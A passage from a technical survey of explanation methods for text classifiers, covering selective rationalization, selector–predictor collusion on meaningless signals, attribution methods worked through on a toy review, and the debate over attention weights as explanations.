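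Jain and colleagues concluded that the trouble came from training the selector and the predictor together. Their alternative, FRESH, works in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and score each input word by its importance to that classifier, using attention weights or gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words of each text, or the unbroken stretch with the highest total score, and throw the rest away.
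3. Train a new classifier on the shortened texts only.

Each step uses standard training, with no sampled masks. The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier. Even if they misrepresent it badly, the new classifier still receives only the words that the system shows to the user.

The table compares the best version of each method by F1 score, with the range over five seeds in brackets:

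| Data set and share of text kept | Full text | Lei's model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| AG News (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Medical abstracts (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) |
| Long film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
| Questions about a passage (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) |

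FRESH scored higher on four of the five datasets, and its results usually varied much less. The comparison slightly favors FRESH because it sets the best of four FRESH versions against the best of two. FRESH lost the most on SST, where sentences average 17 words, so a fifth of a sentence is only three or four words. A long film review repeats its verdict many times, so almost any large piece is enough to identify it. When Jain and colleagues showed people a randomly chosen stretch of each review, the majority answer was right for 84% of the reviews. A high score on long texts is therefore weak evidence that a system has picked the best words.

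### Giving up exclusion to keep the accuracy

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, objected that hiding most of the text from the predictor costs too much accuracy. In their system the classifier reads everything, and a second network, the extractor, marks the words that supposedly mattered. Training minimises a weighted sum of

- the classifier's ordinary error
- a penalty if the classifier still does well without the marked words
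- a penalty if it does badly with the marked words alone
- a penalty if the extractor's marks differ from those that people made

Picking the top-scoring words is another discrete step that blocks gradients. If the two networks share no weights, the penalties for removing or isolating words can change only the classifier, and the extractor learns only from the words that people marked. An explanation is usually meant to fit the model, but here the classifier comes to depend on whatever the extractor highlights. This can make the highlights more accurate by changing the model they describe.

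On SST, this version of UNIREX was 93.8% accurate, the same as an ordinary classifier, while FRESH was 78.8% accurate. Chan and colleagues averaged results over selections of 1% to 50% of the words. In a short sentence, 1% is at most one word, which probably explains part of FRESH's lower accuracy. On long film reviews, FRESH scored 94.0 and the ordinary classifier 95.3.

UNIREX gains accuracy by giving up the guarantee that only the highlighted words affect the prediction. On SST, the probability of the predicted label fell by 0.17 on average when the classifier received only the highlighted words, so the other words had some influence.

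All these comparisons used recurrent networks or small transformers such as BERT, so the loss of accuracy could be quite different for a current language model.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose a selector keeps only "enjoyable" from "not bad, enjoyable". The predictor then computes its output from "enjoyable" alone, because unselected words cannot reach it. Replacing "not bad" with any other two words would not change the prediction, as long as the selector still kept only "enjoyable".

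However, changing those words could change the mask because the selector reads the whole text. If the review said "very bad, enjoyable", the selector might keep "bad" instead, and the prediction would probably flip. In the original review, "not" may be why the selector dropped "bad", in which case it affected the outcome without appearing in the rationale. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not readily show why it selected particular words, and that they don't clearly understand how the classifier uses them.

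Even the narrow guarantee depends on where the mask is applied. A transformer's attention mixes information between positions, so if the hidden states were masked after the network had processed the full text, the remaining states would still carry information about the dropped words. Paranjape and colleagues therefore apply the same mask to every attention head in every layer of the predictor. FRESH avoids the problem by giving its classifier only the selected words, as a new text.

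Masks with values between 0 and 1 also weaken the guarantee. Even after training, HardKuma can let a word through at, say, 58% strength, and a plain highlight makes that word look the same as one at full strength. Its recurrent predictor also takes a step for each dropped word, with zeros in place of the embedding, so it can still use the length of the text and the position of the gaps.

The choice of words can also carry information. Training rewards any selection from which the predictor can recover the label, so the two networks could learn to keep a comma for good reviews and a full stop for bad ones. The guarantee that the prediction depends only on the selected words would still hold.

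## How selector and predictor can settle on a meaningless signal

Suppose the selector keeps one full stop from every positive review and nothing from the negative ones. The predictor then only has to answer "positive" whenever its input contains a full stop. If the selector can tell positive reviews from negative ones, the predictions will be right, and the user will see a highlighted full stop as the reason for each positive rating.

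The selector doesn't receive the label, but it reads the whole review and can work out the rating from the words, as any classifier would. Nothing in the objective that Lei and colleagues used favours real evidence over punctuation, and the length penalty favours punctuation. With their settings for beer reviews, the total penalty for selecting one full stop in the middle of a review is about a fifth of the penalty for selecting a phrase of 20 words.

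Researchers call this failure *degeneration* or *collusion*, although neither network plans anything. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe a trained model that correctly rated a beer's appearance as positive from a full stop alone. They picked this example by hand, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

Removing punctuation from the data would not help. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a code in which the selector keeps the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other, whatever those words are. Better training may not help either. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, point out that powerful networks are better able to develop a shared code.

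### How a neutral pattern becomes a clue

Full stops are about equally common in positive and negative reviews, so finding one in the original text reveals nothing about the rating. But the predictor receives only what the selector kept. If half of all reviews are positive, and the selector keeps a full stop in a share *a* of the positive reviews and a share *b* of the negative ones, then

probability of "positive", given a kept full stop = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

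| *a* | *b* | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

An untrained selector could easily start in the second row, because its choices depend on the rest of the text and may differ slightly between positive and negative reviews. The predictor learns to lean towards "positive" when it receives a full stop. Keeping full stops in positive reviews then lowers the error, so the next update makes the selector do it more often. This moves the two networks down the table.

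The selector can create a correlation between a pattern and the label even when the data set is perfectly clean. Liu, Niu and colleagues describe such a pattern as independent of the label in the data but dependent on it given a particular selector. Earlier work had treated the selected fragments as ordinary samples from the data.

### Two experiments

Liu, Niu and colleagues tested how easily a predictor learns from meaningless fragments. They trained the selector only to keep about 10% of each review in few pieces, without rewarding it for the predictor's accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy in rating a beer's aroma on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor was right only about 58% of the time when given the same fragments, so the fragments apparently contained little real sentiment.

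This shows that a predictor can fit almost anything, but not that the two networks had developed a code. The selector was not rewarded for encoding the label, and the predictor did much worse on new reviews, where a working code would still have worked. This suggests that the predictor had memorised the training examples. The 58% figure may also understate how much sentiment the fragments contained, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments.

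Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, planted a code deliberately. They first trained the selector to keep a review's first word for one class and drop it for the other, and stopped when this choice matched the label in about 76% of cases. Then they trained the selector and predictor together in the usual way, on ratings of how a beer feels in the mouth. Without the planted code, Lei's model was 90.0% accurate, and the words it selected had an overlap of 65.5 with the words people had marked. The overlap is an F1 score from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model selects most of the marked words and few others. With the code, accuracy was still 87.6%, but the overlap fell to 8.8.

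Someone who checked only the accuracy would have missed the failure almost entirely. The experiment shows that further training fails to remove a code once it works, but because the starting point was artificial, it doesn't establish how often ordinary training reaches a state like that one.

### An attacker that searches for codes

Liu, Niu and colleagues propose a remedy that exploits the fact that the patterns used in such codes can also be found in reviews of the other class. They add a third network, the *attacker*, which also selects words from each review but is trained to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can do this by picking a full stop from a negative review. This is harder when the predictor relies on phrases such as "a lovely aroma", which rarely appear in negative reviews.

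The predictor then learns to output the true label when given the selector's words, and a probability of 0.5 for each class when given the attacker's words, as if those words were noise. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks.

Liu, Niu and colleagues calculate that the predictor will still treat praise as a positive sign, even though the attacker also finds real praise in some negative reviews and trains the predictor to treat it as noise. Suppose a phrase of praise is as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. The predictor receives it equally often from the selector, with a target of 1, and from the attacker, with a target of 0.5, so it settles on the average, a 0.75 probability that the review is positive. The probability is higher if the phrase is rarer in negative reviews. If the phrase appears in every positive review but only a fifth of the negative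 ones, the probability is (1 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 1.2, or about 0.92.

The same calculation applies to a full stop, which is in nearly every review and would also get 0.75. The remedy therefore makes the code a weaker clue than real praise, without forbidding it, so the selector does better by switching to praise. Once the selector stops using full stops, only the attacker supplies them, and their probability falls to 0.5.

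The attack results suggest that this works. Against an ordinary predictor, the attacker succeeded very often, while against a predictor trained to resist it, its success rate was around 50%, no better than chance. The effect on the selected words is less certain. Liu, Niu and colleagues reported higher overlap with human marks in every comparison with Lei's model, but they ran each text experiment with only one random seed. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, a paper by much of the same team, repeated the comparison with five seeds:

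| Overlap with human marks | One seed: Lei's model | One seed: with attacker | Five seeds: Lei's model | Five seeds: with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 46.8 | 47.1 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 36.5 |

The single-seed models kept about 10% of the text and the others about 15%, so only the gains are comparable. With five seeds, the gains were between 0.3 and 1.8 points, mostly smaller than the variation between seeds. The large gain for hotel service was probably due largely to a weak baseline, which the researchers had copied from the 2022 paper.

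### What the other remedies assume

Yu, Chang and colleagues looked at the words the selector throws away. Under a full-stop code, all the real evidence is among them, so a second predictor that reads only the discarded words should do well. They trained such a predictor and added a penalty to the selector's error:

penalty = max(0, error of the predictor − error of the second predictor + margin)

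With a margin of 0.5, the selector receives a penalty of 0.5 for a code that leaves both predictors with an error of 0.1. If the discarded words are useless and the second predictor's error rises to 0.7, the penalty disappears.

They tested this partly on a selector that was especially prone to collusion because it first predicted the label from the full text, then used that prediction to choose words. On short passages about a beer's appearance, the main predictor was 87.0% accurate, but a classifier trained on the discarded words reached 85.8%, so the selector had left out nearly all the evidence. With the penalty, the figures were 85.3% and 73.6%. The method assumes that the evidence fits within the length limit, so the selector will always leave some out when a long review repeats its verdict in every paragraph.

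*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses competing selectors instead of checking the discarded words. One selector picks evidence for a class from texts that belong to it, while another tries to pick equally convincing evidence for the same class from texts that don't. The second selector can easily match punctuation, so choosing punctuation gives the first no advantage. Like the attacker, this method relies on real evidence being harder to find in texts of the wrong class.

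Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to the two networks learning at different speeds. The predictor adapts quickly to an untrained selector's poor choices and then reinforces them. Lei's model selected better words when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. Liu and Wang's method, FR, makes both networks share one encoder, the part that turns words into vectors. For the selector to choose well, the encoder has to ignore tokens that carry no information about the label, and the predictor then can't distinguish one meaningless selection from another. They prove this only for a model that fits the data perfectly, which no real model does. In the planted-code experiment, FR's overlap fell from 67.0 to 51.0, a much smaller drop than for Lei's model, although the proof would suggest complete protection.

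Some meaningless signals are already in the data. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, added a comma or full stop to film reviews so that the mark matched the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 70% in the other. Lei's model highlighted the added mark in 78% of the test reviews. In the test data the mark usually matched the wrong label, and the model was 72% accurate. Their method trains two predictors on the selected words, and one also receives which half the review came from. This extra information improves prediction if the selection contains the mark, because the mark is more reliable in one half, so they penalise the selector whenever the better-informed predictor does better. The resulting model never highlighted the marks and was 87% accurate.

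This assumes that misleading correlations vary between known groups of data while the real evidence keeps the same relation to the label. A code the selector produces could work equally well in both halves, making the penalty zero. Liu, Niu and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that look for false correlations only in the original data. The second predictor from 2019 has the opposite weakness. Chang, Zhang and colleagues note that it would force the selector to include the added punctuation, since leaving it out would help the second predictor.

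Liu, Deng and colleagues reward the selector for the length (norm) of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the selected words, rather than for accuracy. The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, which found that a network tends to produce long vectors for inputs it has learned to use and short ones for inputs it hasn't. The team was mainly trying to solve a different problem. Accuracy hardly improves once a selection contains about 60% of the right words, so rewarding accuracy does little to make the selector find the rest, whereas the vector's length keeps growing as more of them are selected.

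Over five seeds, this raised the overlap from 66.5 to 72.7 for appearance and from 35.6 to 39.8 for hotel cleanliness, with smaller gains for aroma and service. Collusion is still conceivable, because the method assumes that the predictor has mostly learned from the right words. If it has learned to use full stops, they may produce long vectors too. In the same comparison, the noise-injection method of Storek and colleagues did slightly worse than Lei's model on three of the four data sets and about the same on the other.

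Most of these methods used small recurrent networks, and results were worse with larger pretrained models. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* that Lei's design had an overlap of 41.8 on beer aroma with a recurrent network, but 32.0 with BERT. They counted a selection as a failure if the prediction was right, the selection included at most 20% of the words people had marked, and at least 30% of it was punctuation or words such as "the" and "of". BERT failed in this way on 48% of the test reviews. Ordinary prose contains many such words, so 30% is a low threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the failure rate was 12%.

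They attribute this to BERT's last layers mixing so much context into every position that the vectors for different words become alike and the selector can't tell them apart. They therefore use the first seven of BERT's twelve layers as the selector, which drops words in two stages, and the other five as the predictor. During training, the predictor also reads the full text, and a penalty discourages selections that lead to worse predictions than the full text. For beer aroma, the overlap was 64.0, compared with 49.1 for the best earlier method with BERT.

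Splitting one model this way could weaken the guarantee that dropped words have no influence. The paper describes the predictor's input as only the selected words, but BERT's later layers normally take hidden states as input, which would already include information from the dropped words.

### Whether the selected words explain the decision

A remedy can make a code between selector and predictor less likely, but it can't rule one out. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the term *Trojan explanation* for a selection that carries information in a way its reader wouldn't expect. The selection could encode the label in the positions of the kept words, the number of capital letters, or the absence of any evidence for the other class.

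To see whether this could happen in trained models, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict each model's decision from its mask alone, without the words. For Lei's model, this worked for 69% of film reviews, where guessing would give 50%, and for 41% of news articles with four possible topics. For FRESH, which trains its parts separately, the figures were lower, at 54% and 35%. Jacovi and Goldberg say that these results don't prove the predictors use the signal. Some of the accuracy may not even come from which words were selected, because a mask has one entry per word and so reveals the text's length, which may differ between news topics.

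A selection can also mislead when it contains no code. In an invented example from the same paper, a model reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it keeps only "disappointed", and the predictor answers "negative", as almost anyone would from that word. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the prediction. The predictor used only the highlighted word, but the selector had in effect already made the decision because of "Iran".

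Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, use this to object to the whole design. They start with an ordinary, opaque classifier that reads the full text. A selector keeps the first word if the classifier's answer is "positive" and the first two words if it is "negative", and a predictor learns to infer the answer from the number of words. The system is as accurate as the opaque classifier and no easier to understand. The selector could instead keep the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the classifier's answer. The highlights would then look sensible, but the decision would still come from the opaque classifier. A single network trained to imitate the classifier and selector together would look like any other rationale model.

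They argue that a second predictor given the discarded words would not catch such a code, because the selector could keep all the real evidence along with the code, and the main predictor could use only the code. They conclude that a selection explains a decision only if we also understand how the selector chose the words. Otherwise, accepting the selection is much like accepting an opaque model's prediction.

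The construction proves that selecting first and predicting second doesn't guarantee an explanation, but it doesn't show that trained models behave this way. Zheng and colleagues therefore also tested how predictable real selectors are. They replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selection changed in 23% of those cases for Lei's model and 34% for HardKuma. With HardKuma, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten examples of a model's selections and then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give.

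These results support the claim that selectors are hard to understand, but they are weak evidence of hidden codes. A sentence may contain several equally good pieces of evidence, and a small change could alter which one the selector picks. Zheng and colleagues also counted a HardKuma word as selected whenever its mask value was above zero, so some of the changes in selection may reflect only tiny changes in mask value.

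Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the prediction before selecting the words. The model first predicts from the full text, then a selector looks for words that lead the same model to the same answer, and a final run on those words alone checks that they do. Because the decision has already been made, the selector can't use its choice of words to signal the label to the predictor, and accuracy doesn't suffer. Zheng and colleagues object that text with words missing may be unlike anything the model was trained on, so the final run could produce arbitrary answers. Jacovi and Goldberg partly allow for this by including randomly shortened texts in training.

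Their guarantee is also limited, because the verified words support the decision but may omit some of what caused it, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. In the film review, the model could have answered "negative" because of "Iran", and "disappointed" alone could still produce that answer and pass the check.

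## Scoring the input words of a model that is already trained

Attribution methods help explain why an existing model gave a particular answer, which building a new model around a selector does not. They take the trained model and one input text, and give each token an *attribution score*, a number for how much the token contributed to one output. The table that organises Madsen and colleagues' survey shows that the methods need different kinds of access to the model. Some only run the model on changed inputs, others need its gradients, and others use attention weights, which exist only in models with an attention mechanism.

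The toy classifier for "not bad, enjoyable" is small enough that we can compare the methods by hand. Its score is 2*e* − 2*b* + 3*nb*, which gives 3 for the full review and 0 for an empty text.

### Leaving one word out

The simplest attribution score is the change in the output when one word disappears:

attribution of word *i* = *f*(full text) − *f*(text without word *i*)

Deleting "not" lowers the toy score from 3 to 0, deleting "bad" lowers it to 2, and deleting "enjoyable" lowers it to 1. The attributions are therefore 3, 1 and 2, which add up to 6, twice the score. This happens because the combination of "not" and "bad" adds 3 points that are lost when either word is deleted, so those points are counted in both words' attributions.

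Deleting one word at a time can miss words that matter when another word has the same effect. Suppose a model answers "positive" whenever it finds "great" or "superb". If a review contains both, deleting either one changes nothing, so both words get a score of 0 even though they are the only reason for the answer.

The method needs one run on the full text and one with each word removed, so a beer review of 145 words takes 146 runs. It works even if the model's internals are secret. But a text with a missing word may be unlike anything the model was trained on, and then the change in output is partly due to the unfamiliar text.

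### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient estimates the effect of every word at once. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the rate at which the output would change if any single number in any embedding changed slightly. A common method then scores each token by multiplying each entry of its gradient by the matching entry of its embedding and adding up the products.

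If *n*, *b* and *e* can take any value between 0 and 1, the toy score's gradient at the full review is 3 for "not", 1 for "bad" and 2 for "enjoyable". These values exactly match the results of leaving out each word because the formula is a straight line in each variable. The probability instead follows the logistic curve, which is nearly flat at 0.953, so its gradients are only 0.14, 0.05 and 0.09. They add up to 0.27, although deleting "not" alone would lower the probability by 0.45. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, which may barely alter a confident model's output.

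*Integrated gradients* deals with the flat region by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral input, the *baseline*, to the real one:

attribution of *i* = (*x*ᵢ − baseline*ᵢ*) × average gradient for *i* along the path

The baseline is an empty text. A fraction α of the way along the path, *n*, *b* and *e* all equal α. The gradient for "not" is 3α, which averages 1.5 over the path. For "bad" it is −2 + 3α, which averages −0.5, and for "enjoyable" it is always 2. The three averages add up to 3, the difference between the review's score and the baseline's. Researchers call this property *completeness*.

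*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that the definition needs a baseline. A model that outputs 5 for every input uses none of its features, so every attribution should be 0, but without a baseline to subtract, the attributions would have to add up to 5. The attributions also depend on which baseline is chosen. If the path starts from the one-word text "not" instead of an empty text, *n* equals 1 along the whole path, and the attributions become 0, 1 and 2. They still add up to 3, but "not" now gets no credit and "bad" counts in favour of the review.

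No text is obviously neutral for a real model. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) starts from a vector of zeros, while *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) starts from the embedding of an end-of-sequence token and takes 20 steps. Each step requires computing another gradient at a point between two embeddings, and that point may not correspond to any word.

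### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among the players. For text, it is computed by adding the review's words one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each word makes to the score. "Bad" lowers the score by 2 in the half of the orders where it is added before "not" and raises it by 1 in the rest, so its average is −0.5. "Not" adds 3 if "bad" is already there and nothing if it isn't, for an average of 1.5. "Enjoyable" always adds 2.

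Integrated gradients gives the same numbers when it starts from an empty text. The two methods agree here because the toy formula only adds and multiplies the variables, with no powers or curves. They usually differ for a neural network.

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the words. The toy review has 8 subsets, but a beer review has far too many to run, so practical versions such as SHAP estimate the average from a sample. Most of the sampled texts are fragments that nobody would write.

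### Local surrogates

LIME approximates the model's behavior near one text with a simpler model that a person can read. It deletes words at random to make many versions of the text, runs the original model on each, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which words remain. The fit gives more weight to versions closer to the original text. Each word's coefficient in the formula is its attribution.

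When all eight versions of the toy review have equal weight, the best-fitting coefficients are 1.5, −0.5 and 2. If each deleted word halves a version's weight, the second coefficient, which belongs to "bad", becomes exactly 0. If each deleted word divides the weight by nine, the fit depends mostly on nearly complete reviews, and the coefficients become 2.7, 0.7 and 2. The sign of a word's attribution can therefore depend on a setting that users may never look at. LIME also needs many runs on a long text, and its scores vary somewhat with the random sample.

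### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the value of the output and passes it backward through the network. At every layer, a rule divides the value among the units that produced it, so the total stays the same down to the input.

A sum is easy to divide because each term receives what it contributed, but there is no obvious way to divide a product. Splitting the 3 points from "not bad" equally gives scores of 1.5, −0.5 and 2. Another option is to treat "not" as a switch that changes how "bad" counts and give all 3 points to "bad", which makes the scores 0, 1 and 2. Transformers contain many such products, because attention multiplies vectors by weights and gated neurons multiply two comparisons. RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues used to find circuits of neurons, follows the second approach.

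Relevance propagation needs only one backward pass, but it requires suitable rules for each kind of layer, and writing them is laborious, according to Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*.

| Method | "not" | "bad" | "enjoyable" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving one word out, or gradient of the score | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Shapley values, or integrated gradients from an empty text | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 3 |
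| Integrated gradients from the text "not" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| LIME, all versions weighted equally | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| LIME, mostly nearly complete versions | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2 | 5.4 |
| Relevance propagation, "not" as a switch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The methods disagree about whether "bad" raised or lowered the score and whether "not" or "enjoyable" mattered most, but no row contains a mistake. The first row shows the effect of leaving "bad" out of the review, which would lower the score by 1. The second row also covers all the shorter texts that can be made from the same words. When the words are added one at a time, "bad" comes before "not" in half of the possible orders, so there is nothing yet to reverse it.

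### From scores to a rationale

Turning scores into a rationale requires a cut-off. As in FRESH, the rationale can be the *k* highest-scoring words or the *k* consecutive words with the highest total score.

This choice can matter as much as the choice of method. For *k* = 2, leaving one word out and Shapley values both select "not" and "enjoyable", though they rank the two differently. If the words must be neighbours (ignoring the comma), leaving one word out selects "not bad", with a total score of 4, while Shapley values select "bad, enjoyable", which scores 1.5 compared with 1 for "not bad". The toy classifier gives "bad, enjoyable" on its own a probability of only 0.5.

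Chrysostomou and Aletras let the scoring method, the rationale's length and the type of selection vary from text to text. Their procedure deletes each candidate rationale from the text and keeps the one whose deletion changes the model's output the most. It can skip 2% of the tokens at each step to save time, which made it about seven times faster on long texts. When only the scoring method varied, the rationales were more comprehensive than those from any of six fixed methods on all four data sets, and significantly more sufficient in 18 of 24 comparisons. The gain in comprehensiveness is almost guaranteed, because comprehensiveness measures nearly the same thing that the procedure maximises. The gain in sufficiency is better evidence that no single method is best for every text.

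Another approach is to search for the selection directly. Brinner and Zarrieß give each word a mask value λ between 0 and 1 and mix the word's embedding with that of a padding token, which the model has learned to ignore. They then adjust the values by gradient descent to minimise

−log P(class | kept part) + log P(class | removed part) + length penalty + smoothness penalty

In earlier sections, a selector learned one policy for a whole data set. The method here runs a new optimisation for each text and leaves the model unchanged. Its drawbacks are that it needs many gradient steps and gives the model inputs that are part word and part padding.

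Without the smoothness penalty, and with a mild length penalty, this objective would keep "not" and "enjoyable" in the toy review and remove "bad", because "bad" alone has a probability of 0.12, which makes the second term very favourable. This would split the phrase "not bad". Brinner and Zarrieß want to avoid such splits because "good" has a different effect after "not", and a reader needs to see the surrounding words to know whether there is a "not". They let each word's weight spread to its neighbours along a bell curve and reward wide curves, so the mask tends to keep whole phrases.

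### Scoring pairs and groups of words

A more direct remedy is to give "not bad" a score of its own. The interaction between two words is

*f*(both) − *f*(only the first) − *f*(only the second) + *f*(neither)

For "not" and "bad", the interaction is 1 − 0 − (−2) + 0 = 3, and for the other two pairs it is 0. The three interactions and the words' separate effects of 0, −2 and 2 together reproduce the toy formula exactly, which leaves no room for disagreement.

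Sun gives an example from fact-checking in which the name "Rodney" appears in both a claim and the evidence. The match between the two occurrences supports the verdict, but a separate score for each occurrence can't express that. Sun therefore also considers matrices of scores for pairs of tokens, and scores for pairs of longer spans. The drawback is the number of scores, since a 145-word review has 10,440 pairs of words and even more groups of three.

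*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature can't represent even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whereas scores for groups can. The paper uses this result to motivate a network that predicts from groups of features, so the theorem supports changing how models are built as well as how they are scored.

### The dispute over attention weights

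Attention weights look like attribution scores that the model already computes. In the text classifiers of the 2010s, a recurrent network produced one hidden state per word, and a single attention layer averaged these states using weights that added up to one. Researchers often shaded the words by weight and presented the shading as the reason for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on classification, question answering and inference tasks. They first compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by leaving one word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For recurrent networks, the average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.44 on long film reviews and 0.35 on SST, but only 0.07 and 0.21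 for the two classes of a newsgroup data set. In a simpler model that didn't mix context into the word vectors, it was between 0.5 and 0.8.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In a negative film review containing "what a waste of time", the largest original weight was on "waste". An alternative set had its largest weight on "was", and the model's output was 0.01 with either set. They argued that a heat map of the original weights is misleading if the alternative weights would have produced the same prediction. In some cases, such as when a model correctly identified diabetes from a hospital record, changing the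 weights did change the output, probably because a few words were decisive.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested only whether attention weights identify the hidden states that matter to a model's decision, not how those states relate to the original words. Serrano and Smith set one weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In models that attended to sentences, 8% to 12% of texts had a decision that changed when the sentence with the highest weight was removed but not when a random sentence was. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision.

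Serrano and Smith also removed hidden states in order of attention weight until the decision flipped, and compared this with ranking the states by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model whose encoder mixed context into the states, the gradient ranking reached a flip first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result for the simpler model. The difference probably arises because the encoder mixes information from other words into each state, so a weight on the state at "bad" also applies to information from those other words.

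Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had assigned them to each text separately without showing that any model would produce them. A trained model computes its weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

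They first replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On news articles the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention had little to explain there in the first place. For diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Next, they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while using different weights. This worked, with F1 scores as high as the originals', although the weights could not move as far as when each text had its own. Finally, they gave the various weights to a simple network that processes each word without any context, to see whether they helped it (F1 scores):

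| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | SST | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently contain information about which words are relevant to the label. This does not establish the disputed claim, because a word can be relevant to the label without having played any part in the original model's decision. The model trained to produce different weights reached nearly the same decisions, even though its weights were useless to another network. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their results should make researchers hesitate to use attention as the one faithful account of a prediction, though they allowed that it could be a plausible one.

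The dispute has not been fully settled. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several later fixes, such as accounting for the length of the vectors that the attention weights multiply, and mentions researchers who questioned why attention was needed for this purpose when other attribution methods already existed. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still offers attention over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation, but checks it by removing the highest-weighted sentences.

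The original experiments used a single attention layer, whereas a current language model has many heads in each of dozens of layers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined attention in a language model told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the model had the strongest tendency to use it, the forbidden word in the instruction received on average 0.011 of the attention when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The paper describes attention as a sign of where information is routed, which doesn't establish that the model used that information. Attention weights can therefore suggest which words to test, but they can't replace the test.

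### What no attribution method can guarantee

Methods that don't use attention also disagree with each other, though less. In Jain and Wallace's recurrent models, the τ between gradients and leaving one word out was on average 0.2 to 0.25 higher than the τ between either method and attention. That puts it between 0.5 and 0.6, so the two methods ordered a fifth to a quarter of all word pairs differently.

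Listing the properties a good method should have, and choosing the method that has them, might settle such conflicts. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examined two popular properties, completeness and *linearity*. Linearity requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

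A model with a single input *x* shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare two models:

- *f*(*x*) = *x*
- *g*(*x*) = 3*x* up to *x* = 0.5, and 2 − *x* after that

Both *f* and *g* are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so completeness forces the attribution to be 1 for each. But if *x* rises slightly above 1, *f* goes up and *g* goes down. Someone who has only the attribution can't tell which will happen. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because each feature can have its own function of this kind. The plain gradient is 1 for *f* and −1 for *g*, so it correctly predicts the direction of the change.

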